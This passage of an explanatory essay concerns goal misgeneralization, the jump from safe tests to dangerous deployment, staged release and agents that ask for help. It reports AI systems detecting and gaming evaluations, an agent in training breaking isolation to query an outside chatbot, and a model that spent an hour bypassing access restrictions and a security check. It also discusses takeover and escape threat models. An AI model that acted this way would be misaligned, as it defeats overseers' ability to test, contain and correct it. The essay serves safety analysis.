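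A flawed signal can even make failures harder to see. *the case for satiating cheaply satisfied ai preferences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a system that sometimes subverts its developers' control. The developers catch and penalize some of these cases, so training favours versions of the system that avoid misbehaviour the developers could plausibly catch. After several rounds, they see no misbehaviour. Christiano's argument avoids this problem only because it assumes a reward that is correct on average for every decision, including those that would have fooled a reviewer, so hiding a mistake gains no reward.

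### Following a shift without new labels

A separate body of theory shows that a system can sometimes adapt to a shift without reliable feedback afterwards, if the change comes in small enough steps. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The classifier starts with correctly labelled examples and then receives only unlabelled ones from a series of slowly changing distributions. At each stage it labels the new examples itself and trains on those labels, a method called self-training.

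This can work because a good classifier leaves a margin, a gap between its decision boundary and most of the examples. If no example moves further than the margin, the examples the classifier had right stay on the correct side of the boundary. Most of the labels it assigns are then correct, and training on them produces a new boundary with a new margin. After one large move, many examples may be on the wrong side, and the classifier would be training on its own mistakes. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which a classifier that starts with no errors gets everything wrong after two small shifts, and self-training directly on the final data does not help.

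Their guarantee assumes that some linear classifier does well at every stage, that the proportions of the categories stay fixed, that the examples are not too large on average, and that each shift is smaller than the margin. Let s be the size of one shift as a fraction of the margin. Apart from terms for limited data and for the error of the best available classifier, one round of self-training multiplies the bound on the error by at most

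2/(1 − s).

This factor is 4 for shifts of half the margin and close to 2 even for tiny shifts, so the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of stages. According to Kumar and colleagues' formula for several stages, an initial error of 0.01% could reach about 41% after five shifts of half the margin. They also show that exponential growth can occur. Small steps make a shift possible to follow, but errors can still build up. However, a classifier that starts without errors never makes any if the categories are perfectly separable and data is unlimited.

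In practice, self-training can do much better than the worst case. Kumar and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits rotated by no more than 5 degrees, then tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. It got 31.9% right. Self-training directly on the strongly rotated digits raised this to 33.0%, while self-training on the intermediate angles in order raised it to 87.9%. Pooling the same unlabelled images and ignoring their order gave 38.0%, so most of the benefit came from taking them in sequence.

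In a variation on this experiment, Kumar and colleagues left out the intermediate angles and added more of the strongly rotated digits in each of 20 stages. The overall mixture changed slowly, but each new image was still rotated by about 55 degrees. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as adapting in one jump. A slow increase in the share of unfamiliar cases is therefore not enough for this method, which needs the cases themselves to change slowly.

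That limits what the theory offers for goal misgeneralization. In the previous section's worked example, conflicts between the goals become more common only slowly, but each one may arise in a situation quite unlike anything in training. Self-training also has no independent source of correct answers, so a system that follows a proxy will label new cases according to that proxy. A CoinRun agent trained this way would treat the right-hand end of the level as the correct destination, however slowly the coin moved away from it. Correcting the goal requires feedback from a source that can distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

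## The case that the decisive change is a jump

Feedback can correct a wrong goal only while people can still give it. Some researchers expect that advanced AI systems will eventually be able to stop people from giving feedback, for example by seizing control of the computers that run them. However slowly the systems and their uses change before then, nobody will have seen how a system behaves with this option until one has it for the first time.

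### Safe and dangerous inputs

Carlsmith divides an AI system's inputs into safe and dangerous ones. An input here means the system's whole situation, including its tools, permissions and history as well as the text it receives. A dangerous input gives the system a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, such as escaping the developers' control or taking over the world. The system has no such opportunity on a safe input, though it may still misbehave.

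Developers can train and test a system on safe inputs as often as they like. They can directly test whether it would turn down a catastrophic opportunity only by giving it one, and if it accepted, they could not undo the result. Good behaviour therefore has to carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones without a trial run. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental problem in giving AI systems safe motives.

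More training on safe inputs does not solve this problem, because the training score does not measure behavior in situations that never occur in training. In CoinRun, the researchers could have moved the coin in some of the training levels, but here, adding the missing situations means taking the risk that the training was supposed to remove.

Dangerous inputs can occur before a product's release, for example in a training environment with a security hole, and a released system may receive only safe inputs if oversight is strong enough. Safe and dangerous inputs can also look identical. Suppose a company's reviewers can block any harmful action but have time to watch only one task in ten. The other nine are then dangerous, and the system may be unable to distinguish them from the one being watched.

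### Why AI makes the leap harder

Trusting someone with an opportunity they have never had before is not always worrying. Carlsmith gives the example of a best friend, whom he can trust not to kill him even though the friend has never had the chance. He lists five difficulties that make AI systems harder to trust in this way.

Developers may misjudge behaviour even on safe inputs. If a system takes many complicated actions in a field they don't understand, or tells lies they can't detect, they may reward the wrong things and instil motives that lead to worse behaviour later. Even when developers recognize bad behaviour, they may not be able to train it away. Carlsmith's example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. Models could refuse these prompts, and developers could see when they didn't, but when he was writing in 2025 nobody had found a way to make them refuse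 reliably.

Developers also can't produce some inputs that would be safe. They can't show a system a world in which someone has really cured cancer, and they can't run thousands of training tasks that each take months. Fewer inputs are safe as systems improve. Any long conversation might be dangerous if the system is good enough at manipulating people, and access to most computer networks might be dangerous if it is good enough at hacking. In the extreme case, developers have no safe way to test a new level of ability.

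The fourth difficulty is that the system may be working against the test. If researchers train a system on situations A and it then behaves well in different situations B, they normally have some reason to expect good behaviour in situations C, which they can't test. That reason is much weaker if the system detects that B is a test and behaves well in order to reach C. Finally, researchers understand little of what happens inside these systems, so they have to rely heavily on behaviour. A superhuman system might use concepts that people can't follow.

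Carlsmith doesn't claim that these difficulties make catastrophe inevitable. A system that developers have accidentally rewarded for cheating may keep cheating on its tasks without ever trying to take over. Much of the disagreement about the leap is over how often such cheating leads to takeover attempts, which is still an open question.

### A test has to be safe

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* argues that a test of an untrusted system can only be so realistic, because testers have to restrict the harm it can do. Useful deployment requires letting the system affect the world, which also lets it do some harm. Test designers can copy the documents, the data and the replies from other software, but they can't copy the system's power to do damage without making the test dangerous. This unavoidable difference between testing and deployment is the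 safe-to-dangerous shift.

A system waiting for a chance to do harm could behave well unless it met something that could not occur in a test. It would not have to tell tests from deployment every time, and a few such cases might be enough. Carlsmith gives the example of the factors of a very large number. The system could check them by multiplying, but a test designer who didn't know the factors could not fake them.

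To measure how well a system can recognize a test, developers need to know how it behaves in deployment, but they can't safely deploy it until they know it is trustworthy. They could build two kinds of test, one of which imitates deployment, and see whether the system treats them differently, but a capable system might recognize both as tests. Carlsmith likewise doubts that developers can rely on fake opportunities to misbehave, because that would require deceiving a system that may be cleverer than they are.

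The researchers who described the shift mostly treat safe and dangerous as two categories, but they acknowledge that in practice there are degrees between them. A system might therefore give early warning by misbehaving at an intermediate level, where the damage is limited. An impulsive system probably would, but one waiting for its best opportunity would have a reason to pass up smaller ones.

They also describe a problem that develops gradually. A deployed system can look for evidence that it has been in use for some time, such as later dates or the effects of its earlier work. Little of this evidence exists on the first day, so a system could behave well at release and change months later, when its situation no longer resembles any test. Slow change after deployment can therefore produce a situation as unfamiliar as a sudden jump does.

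Their partial answer uses people in place of the untrusted system. A trusted team, helped by language models, tries to tell the tests from real deployment. If the team can't, that is evidence that a system with roughly the abilities of a human expert can't either. They call the solution tentative and expect sufficiently superhuman systems to notice the difference. Even a model at the human level could be unusually good at spotting details that people overlook.

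Current systems are already aware of being tested in some cases. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk summary, reports rates of this awareness of 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works and which tests models for deception, could not fully complete its later assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because this awareness made the results too hard to interpret.

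Developers can reduce the problem. Anthropic ran an automated test suite called Petri on ten models and found that the models were less likely to notice they were in a test when the scenarios were more realistic. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also proposes limiting what models learn about evaluations during training and directly suppressing their awareness of being tested.

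These findings support one part of the argument, that behaviour can depend on whether a situation looks like a test. They don't show that any model is waiting for a chance to do catastrophic harm, because a model that has learned to please graders would also behave better when it detected a grader.

### Mistakes that nobody can take back

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI safety, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that humanity will get one real attempt at controlling artificial superintelligence (ASI), because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. He supports this with three historical cases in which well-prepared people failed.

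In 1982, NASA sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander, which had been operating on Mars for six years, to help its ageing battery. Engineers had built the lander to receive such repairs by radio. But the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact, so it could not send a correction. Online training can also fail through a mistake that disables the means of correcting it, a possibility that Christiano's low-stakes condition rules out by assumption.

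NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier missions to learn from, could test on the ground and understood the physics very well, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity. The leak was gradual, but the engineers saw no failure until it destroyed the probe.

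The third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 after its experience of the First World War. In Yudkowsky's account, French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes, which would have given them time to move troops into position. The Germans came through faster, and France fell. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but it was abrupt relative to correction time because it moved faster than the French could respond.

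Yudkowsky uses the same case to answer the objection that people will have many chances to learn from small failures. France could lose soldiers and positions without losing the war, but it had only one chance at the war as a whole. A shoe company's founder can likewise make several bad shoes and improve them, but may get only one chance to keep the company alive.

Yudkowsky says researchers can and should learn from weaker AI systems, but what they learn has to hold for systems strong enough to kill everyone. A weaker system that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't succeed, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower may return the ten dollars because stealing so little isn't worthwhile.

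One possible answer is to prevent any single system from becoming powerful enough to take over, perhaps by having other AI systems keep it in check. There would then be no critical moment for that system alone, but there could still be one for the group if the systems could coordinate or if several went wrong at about the same time. Yudkowsky replies that any such plan may reduce the risk, but if it fails badly enough, there is still no second attempt.

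His examples show that careful preparation can fail for reasons nobody tested, but not how often it does. He chose three failures, and someone who chose three successful space missions could make preparation look much more reliable. One commenter on the post said, fairly, that it makes few hard claims and mostly argues that problems like this can be very difficult.

### How much earlier attempts can teach

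Few of Yudkowsky's critics deny that some attempts will be critical. In 2022, Christiano accused him of equivocating between the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepted the first claim but expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks thought that talk of a "first critical try" played down the value of earlier, non-critical tries. He suggested that systems might try to deceive people before they were any good at it, which would give developers some chances to find and fix the problem.

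Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never said people would learn nothing, and that the question was whether they would learn enough. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared the dispute to a painter asking whether this month's sales will cover the rent. Saying that the question overlooks how sales help to pay rent doesn't answer it. Another commenter reread the 2022 essay that Christiano and Marks had been discussing and concluded that Christiano had slightly exaggerated its position but Marks had described it accurately. The essay was very pessimistic about what weaker systems could teach.

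Marks then restated his view without the disputed phrase, saying that each level of AI ability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. That probability depends substantially on how people prepare with weaker systems, by studying them, using them for safety research and strengthening society's defences. How much preparation helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. After a limited number of rounds, either a catastrophe occurs or people have AI systems that can handle the later rounds safely.

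This turns the dispute into one about numbers. If pᵢ is the chance of catastrophe at the i-th critical try, given that the earlier ones went well, the chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A commenter who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries supposed, for illustration, that each try has a one-third chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure in two tries is then 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%, and the chance of getting through five tries without a failure is only 13%. But if the lessons from each success halve the risk of the next try (1/3, 1/6, 1/12 and so on), the chance of getting through all five is 48%. We can't tell from historical analogies which assumption is closer to the truth, and Marks complains that Yudkowsky makes little attempt to find out in his post.

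The same commenter pointed out that "first" and "critical" are matters of degree. Launching new astronauts in a capsule identical to ten that have flown safely is hardly a first try, whereas the first rocket to leave the atmosphere faced conditions that no earlier rocket had met. Realistic testing can make an attempt less of a first, and monitoring and backup systems can make its failure less critical. Staged release, in which developers extend a system's use step by step, is meant to do both. The commenter nevertheless put the risk of failure under current plans at 80% or 90%, largely because competition between companies leaves little time for such measures.

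### Why a jump can still go well

Carlsmith accepts that there may be critical tries but thinks people sometimes get them right. His example is the moon landing, a complex project that worked the first time lives depended on it. NASA had practised in lower-stakes situations that were similar enough for it to learn what it needed to know. Carlsmith also stresses that failures short of an existential catastrophe remain informative. For example, if developers catch and stop a system that is trying to take over, they can study what went wrong.

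Each later leap to a new set of dangerous inputs is another critical try, but success at one leap helps with the next. It provides some evidence that the methods work, and it gives developers a capable system they can trust to help them prepare. The evidence is not conclusive, because a misaligned system might pass up one opportunity because it expects a better one.

Carlsmith illustrates how people might practise for a leap by imagining a system that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. In every task, the system can press a button that gives it more computing power, which would help with almost anything, and its developers train it not to. Before it meets any Dolphins fans, they can leave fans of several other teams out of training and then test whether it presses the button when it meets those fans. If it doesn't, they have good reason to expect the same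 with Dolphins fans, as long as it isn't trying to mislead its developers. Carlsmith acknowledges that real power may differ from computing power in ways that no such exercise captures.

Carlsmith returned to the question in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that current training produces systems with strange, inhuman motives that would prove disastrous in a superintelligence. Carlsmith imagines a system that has learned a proxy goal, "schmonesty", which matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Schmonesty might still match honesty on the dangerous inputs the system meets, or it might lead the system to do something odd but harmless. Image classifiers make mistakes that people never would, yet they handle many unfamiliar pictures well enough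 to be useful. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that the learned and intended goals will conflict on those dangerous inputs and that the result will be a dangerous bid for power.

The jump may also be smaller than critics assume. Developers could raise a system's abilities only in settings where it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. The system would then face new options without gaining new abilities at the same time. And when people check only a random sample of otherwise identical tasks, the dangerous inputs may be familiar.

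Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations radically unlike its training, simply because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith considers this plausible but not inevitable. He is less pessimistic than they are but still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives.

### Which steps require deception

Two steps in the argument apply to any wrong goal, even in a system that has never deceived anyone and doesn't know it is being tested. Developers can't safely observe how a system behaves when it has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and they can't undo the catastrophe if one occurs.

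The conclusion that safe tests will give no warning requires a further assumption, that the learned goal conflicts with the intended one mainly on dangerous inputs. For many proxy goals there is no reason to expect this. For instance, researchers who moved the coin in ordinary CoinRun would have seen the agent's fault before it did any harm in Plaut's deadly version of the game. For proxy goals like this one, good behaviour across varied safe tests is evidence that the agent has not learned them, provided the tests include the feature on which the proxy and intended goals differ.

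Some failures appear only on dangerous inputs even though the system isn't deceiving anyone. Carlsmith mentions that a fault may simply be rare. Suppose a system makes a certain mistake in one situation out of 10,000, and the mistake is disastrous only when the input is dangerous. There is a 37% chance that 10,000 safe tests will not reveal it. If the system then handles a million dangerous inputs, it will make the mistake about 100 times. The first disastrous failure can therefore result just from the greater number of inputs, even if the dangerous inputs resemble the tests in every other way.

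Access to power can also make a system with a slightly wrong goal behave differently from one with the intended goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for many purposes, so a system with the wrong goal might have good reason to seize them once it could. On safe inputs it would have no such opportunity, so it would behave well without hiding anything. Carlsmith compares this to the way power corrupts people. Fake opportunities might expose such a system if it believed they were real, because it would not be planning to hold back until later.

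A deceptive system is harder to catch because it misbehaves only where it expects to succeed. More varied tests may not help, since the system would try to behave well whenever it recognized a test. Training against the signs of deception could teach it to hide them better. Carlsmith considers deception the hardest part of the problem and doubts that behavioural tests alone can rule it out, so he wants researchers to develop ways of examining what happens inside the system.

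Plaut treats even this as a failure to generalize, because losing supervision is itself a distribution shift. On this view, a system can behave differently when unsupervised without planning to deceive. If its training rewarded good work only when a grader was present, it may have learned to work well only for graders. Such a system may misbehave in trivial matters as soon as it thinks nobody is checking, which would give developers a low-stakes warning if they later read the logs. A system that was waiting for power would have strong reason to avoid leaving such evidence.

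## The case that developers can choose the size of the step

Even a system that is waiting to gain power gets most of its opportunities from people. Developers decide when to give it a new tool, a larger budget or access to the internet, so they partly decide how abrupt its distribution shifts will be. They can release a system in stages and extend its permissions only after each stage goes well. They can also build systems that stop or ask for help in unfamiliar situations, including ones the developers didn't foresee.

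### Splitting a jump into stages

In the earlier refund example, a company raised its system's limit from $10 to $10,000 in one step. Suppose it instead doubles the limit each time reviewers find no mistakes. Ten doublings bring the limit to $10,240. If the learned and intended goals conflict only on refunds above $500, the first conflict occurs while the limit is $640, so the first mistake can cost at most $640. In general, the first mistake costs no more than twice the smallest refund on which the goals conflict.

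This works only if each stage lasts long enough for large refunds to come up and for reviewers to notice and correct mistakes. Even a long clean record is evidence only about the kinds of decisions made in that stage. Many permissions, such as internet access, also have no natural halfway point, although developers might start with a short list of approved sites.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what happens at each stage.

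During research, OpenAI trains and runs models in isolated environments without internet access, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It tests the isolation by having its strongest models repeatedly try to break through it. Developers can see at this stage whether a model tends to get around restrictions, and the stakes stay low as long as the isolation holds. The isolation partly failed on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training exploited a fault in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the training job stopped two and a half hours after that. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens only the last part of the correction time, since people still have to notice a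 failure and decide that it warrants a halt.

Research can also be larger in scale than release. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A research stage can limit what a system can access while letting it do far more than it will do for any customer.

When OpenAI's staff start using a model for their own work, the model gains access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Before staff get the model, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as evading security limits, and replays records of past work with its coding assistant, Codex. Staff use then shows how the model behaves on real tasks, outside tests. It shows less about how the model behaves with people who want it to do harm, or on work unlike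 that of a software company. Public release exposes the model to both, so OpenAI runs more safety tests before release, including outside testing of its most capable models, and looks for misuse afterwards.

Later stages don't necessarily have higher stakes. A model used by staff can reach the code and machines its developers would need to correct it, which a customer's copy normally can't. For failures that damage the correction process, staff use may therefore be a bigger step than customer release.

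### A failure that staff use revealed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model that could work alone for very long periods. Existing tests had missed these failures, which then appeared in limited staff use. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one task, it was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a public post. It spent about an hour finding a way round the restrictions on outside access, then posted publicly. In another task, it got past a security check through a series of steps and openly stated that it was doing so.

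OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to keep track of instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

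This is the kind of early warning that people who favour staged release hope for, though it may not have been goal misgeneralization. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so part of the problem could have been a capability failure. Limited access also didn't make the failure fully reversible. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. That did little harm because the post described a way to train a small model faster, but confidential data would have been just as hard to take back.

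The repaired system had passed a test on the options it already had. Each later stage adds options that would have been unsafe to include earlier, so staging makes the safe-to-dangerous shift smaller but doesn't remove it.

### Agents that ask for help

Plaut's research agenda starts from the assumption that distribution shift will happen whatever developers do, and that the training data may not settle what a system should do then. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on surfaces holding only mugs and ingredients, and later finds a vase in the way. Its training leaves open whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Constant supervision could catch the mistake, but people are too few and too slow to check every action of many agents.

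He proposes that agents request supervision themselves. An agent would recognize that a situation is unfamiliar or uncertain, ask for help, and do nothing risky until a supervisor answers. One person could then supervise many agents. In staged release, developers choose in advance where to pause, whereas such an agent could pause wherever it met something new.

The idea depends on recognizing the right moments to ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, so that it learned the usual proxy, and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels where the coin had been moved, and could ask the expert what to do at any step. They ran each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000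 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin for a given share of steps on which it asked.

Five of the methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. For example, the agent might ask whenever the probability of its preferred action was lower than in 80% of its training steps. All five did better than never asking, with no significant difference between them. But the agent mostly asked when it had reached the right-hand wall and the level had not ended. It seldom asked when it reached the coin, so it usually asked after making the mistake.

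The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, a method that learns what normal inputs look like and gives unusual ones a high score. They applied it to the screen image and to the agent's internal representation of the image. Both versions did better than the action-based methods, though the image version only barely. Then they gave the agent a fixed chance of asking the expert for help at every step. This clearly beat the five action-based methods and roughly matched Deep-SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked well because many came early in the level, while the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

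Pavel Czempin led the follow-up experiments mentioned earlier, which Plaut summarizes. The two best methods were both simple. One gave the agent a fixed chance of asking the mentor for help at every step, and the other had it ask when its most likely action had a low probability. Deep-SVDD and an ensemble method, both more elaborate, failed to beat a baseline that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Once asked, the mentor took over for the rest of the level. Asking late may have done less harm in this version, because the mentor could go back for the coin instead of giving advice one step at a time. Even so, Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

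### Why an unfamiliar situation can look familiar

A detector of unusual inputs measures how far an input is from the training data, but that distance doesn't distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones. For example, a new background in a game changes most of the screen without changing the right action, while moving the coin changes only a few pixels but can reverse the right action.

The agent's confidence doesn't help much either, because it is about the next action, not the goal. An agent that has learned to move right can be sure of its next move on nearly every screen, with no reason for uncertainty until it reaches the wall, where moving right no longer ends the level.

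Trinh and colleagues looked for the cause by training two more programs directly on levels with moved coins. At every step, each program chose whether the agent or the expert should act. Developers could not do this in practice, because they would need the new situations in advance, but it showed how much a good rule could achieve. Both programs far outperformed every other method. The program that received the screen image chose the expert in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation, and it chose the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin present and 13.4% without. It had learned to choose the expert near ledges, where coins often lay.

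The agent's internal state probably did not represent the coin, because the agent could earn full reward during training without tracking it. If so, a detector that reads this state cannot tell that the coin has moved, because the training that produced the proxy also left out the information the detector needs. This may be less true of large language models, because training on varied text leads them to represent much more than one task requires.

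### An algorithm that provably avoids catastrophe

With a reliable measure of unfamiliarity, asking for help can work even when one mistake would be fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove this for an agent that makes T decisions. At each step t it receives an input x[t] and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on input x, and μ[t](x, y) for the chance that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these numbers, and the agent's regret is

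R = Π μ[t](x[t], m(x[t])) − Π μ[t](x[t], y[t]),

where y[t] is the action taken at step t. The first product is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the second is the agent's. The agent never learns the values of μ, which is realistic, since people can see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was.

The central assumption is local generalization. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

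|μ[t](x, m(x)) − μ[t](x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

In other words, if the mentor's action was safe on a similar input, it is probably safe on this one too. Plaut et al. show that this assumption is not enough by constructing a case with so many small groups of inputs, each with its own safe action, that the agent cannot ask about most of them. Any agent that asks in a vanishing share of steps is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor never would. So they also assume that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies simple enough for ordinary online learning.

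The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. At each step it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability, so that it keeps learning. Otherwise it picks a policy at random according to the weights. It takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has taken the same action on a sufficiently similar input, and asks the mentor if not.

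Learning limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the danger of each one. For inputs described by n numbers, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. With n = 1, L = 1 and a million steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this allows about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of at most 1 percentage point. The agent makes requests in about 10% of steps. Over longer periods it makes more mistakes, but the danger of each one shrinks fast enough that the total risk falls. This guarantee is stronger than Christiano's bound, which becomes uninformative when a single decision can cause a catastrophe.

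But the guarantee weakens rapidly as inputs become more complex. With n = 10, the same formulas allow the agent to ask in about 72% of a million steps, and the share falls to 10% only after 10⁴² steps. The risk is also relative to the mentor's, so an agent that copies a careless mentor may cause the same catastrophes.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to settings where actions permanently change what happens later. They prove that the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's shrinks to zero, as does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. In "Heaven or Hell", a wrong first choice lowers the agent's reward at every later step, so the average gap can shrink to zero only if the chance of choosing wrongly does too. Plaut presents this as theoretical support for asking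 for help in unfamiliar situations, and doesn't intend the algorithm for practical use.

For goal misgeneralization, the weak point is the measure of similarity. Two CoinRun screens, one with the coin just ahead of the agent and one with it just behind, are almost identical but require opposite moves. Plaut and colleagues assume only that situations can be described in some way that makes similar ones require similar actions. The agent still has to use such a description when it judges similarity, and the detectors in the CoinRun experiments evidently did not.

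If no mentor is available, an agent can fall back on an action known to be safe, such as doing nothing. Sarah Liaw and Plaut proved that such an agent can learn when to act and when to hold back, provided that rewards change smoothly with unfamiliarity and that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution. Their algorithm limits the size of its own steps by exploring situations close to its training and always holding back in very distant ones. Because the proof assumes a fixed distribution, it doesn't cover shifts that begin after deployment.

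### Tests on language models

Language models contain some usable information about their own uncertainty. Plaut and two colleagues gave 15 of them multiple-choice questions from five datasets and looked at the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. In models trained for chat, a probability of 90% did not mean that 90% of such answers were correct. Correct answers still tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models.

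A team led by Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri tested a simpler form of caution for agents, quitting the task. Plaut reports that the team gave 12 language models 144 tasks involving simulated tools, and another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Every model attempted every task under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second said the agent could quit at any time, and the third said it must quit if, for example, it could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely.

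Merely mentioning the option raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety on average, more than open-weight models, though some also lost more helpfulness. The change is a paragraph added to the prompt, so anyone can use it.

It is less clear that quitting was the reason. The experiment had no comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so a general reminder to be careful might have worked as well. The results also come from a single benchmark, with an AI system as the judge. The tasks tested whether models recognize a risky action, which is easier than recognizing that they have learned the wrong goal. Plaut knows of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models.

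### Competition, habit and confidence

Both approaches take time, and a company that moves more slowly through each stage may lose customers to a faster one. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, so a leading company can stop, at least for a short time, though OpenAI acknowledged that the pause hurt it competitively. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each one. Common rules would remove some of the advantage of rushing, but the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies or what would count as passing. Plaut thinks developers should not use agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. He expects commercial pressure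 to make some do so anyway, which is one reason he also studies caution without a mentor.

A second worry is that people stop reading the requests they approve. The theorems assume a mentor who gives the same answer however often the agent asks, but a person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. Random asking, which did well in CoinRun, would produce many harmless requests. OpenAI's answer is Auto-review, a separate AI that reviews actions that would take Codex outside its restricted environment. The website Claw Times reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of such requests in internal use. When it refused, Codex found a safer alternative more than half the time without involving the user. Repeated refusals stop the session.

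At that rate, a person would have to read about 1,000 requests to find nine that deserve refusal, which is a good reason to automate the work. The figure doesn't show whether the reviewer refused the right nine. Developers could check by having people examine a sample of the reviewer's approvals, or by inserting requests that it should refuse.

The objection most relevant to goal misgeneralization is that a system confident in the wrong goal has no reason to ask for help. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent might misreport its uncertainty to avoid supervision. He replies that asking for help should be part of how developers train an agent, not a way of catching one that has already gone wrong. If training leaves an agent uncertain about its true objective, it has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it pursue that objective. This is a reasonable aim, but the uncertainty also has to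 carry over to new situations. An agent could learn to ask about the kinds of ambiguity it met in training and still be confident when it faces a new kind.

Developers can also set rules for when an agent asks for help, rather than leaving the decision to the agent. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues makes some requests at random and others based on distance from earlier cases, whatever the favoured policy recommends. In CoinRun, the agent likewise had a fixed chance of asking, whether or not it was uncertain. A company can do the same by requiring approval for certain actions or pausing a session at random. Such rules work only if the agent cannot bypass them, and OpenAI's long-running model bypassed restrictions that had stopped its predecessors. They also need a mentor who recognizes the wrong goal when shown it, and random pauses help little if the agent can do irreparable harm before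 the first one.

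## Does wrong behaviour grow with the size of the shift?

Weekly retraining, staged release and random pauses all work best if a small change in an agent's situation leads to a small failure that people can see. People who expect early failures think this usually happens, while those who expect a decisive jump think an agent may go through many small changes without a visible failure and then do serious harm after one more. Researchers can test this wherever they can change the situation gradually, but in many known experiments they made a single large change.

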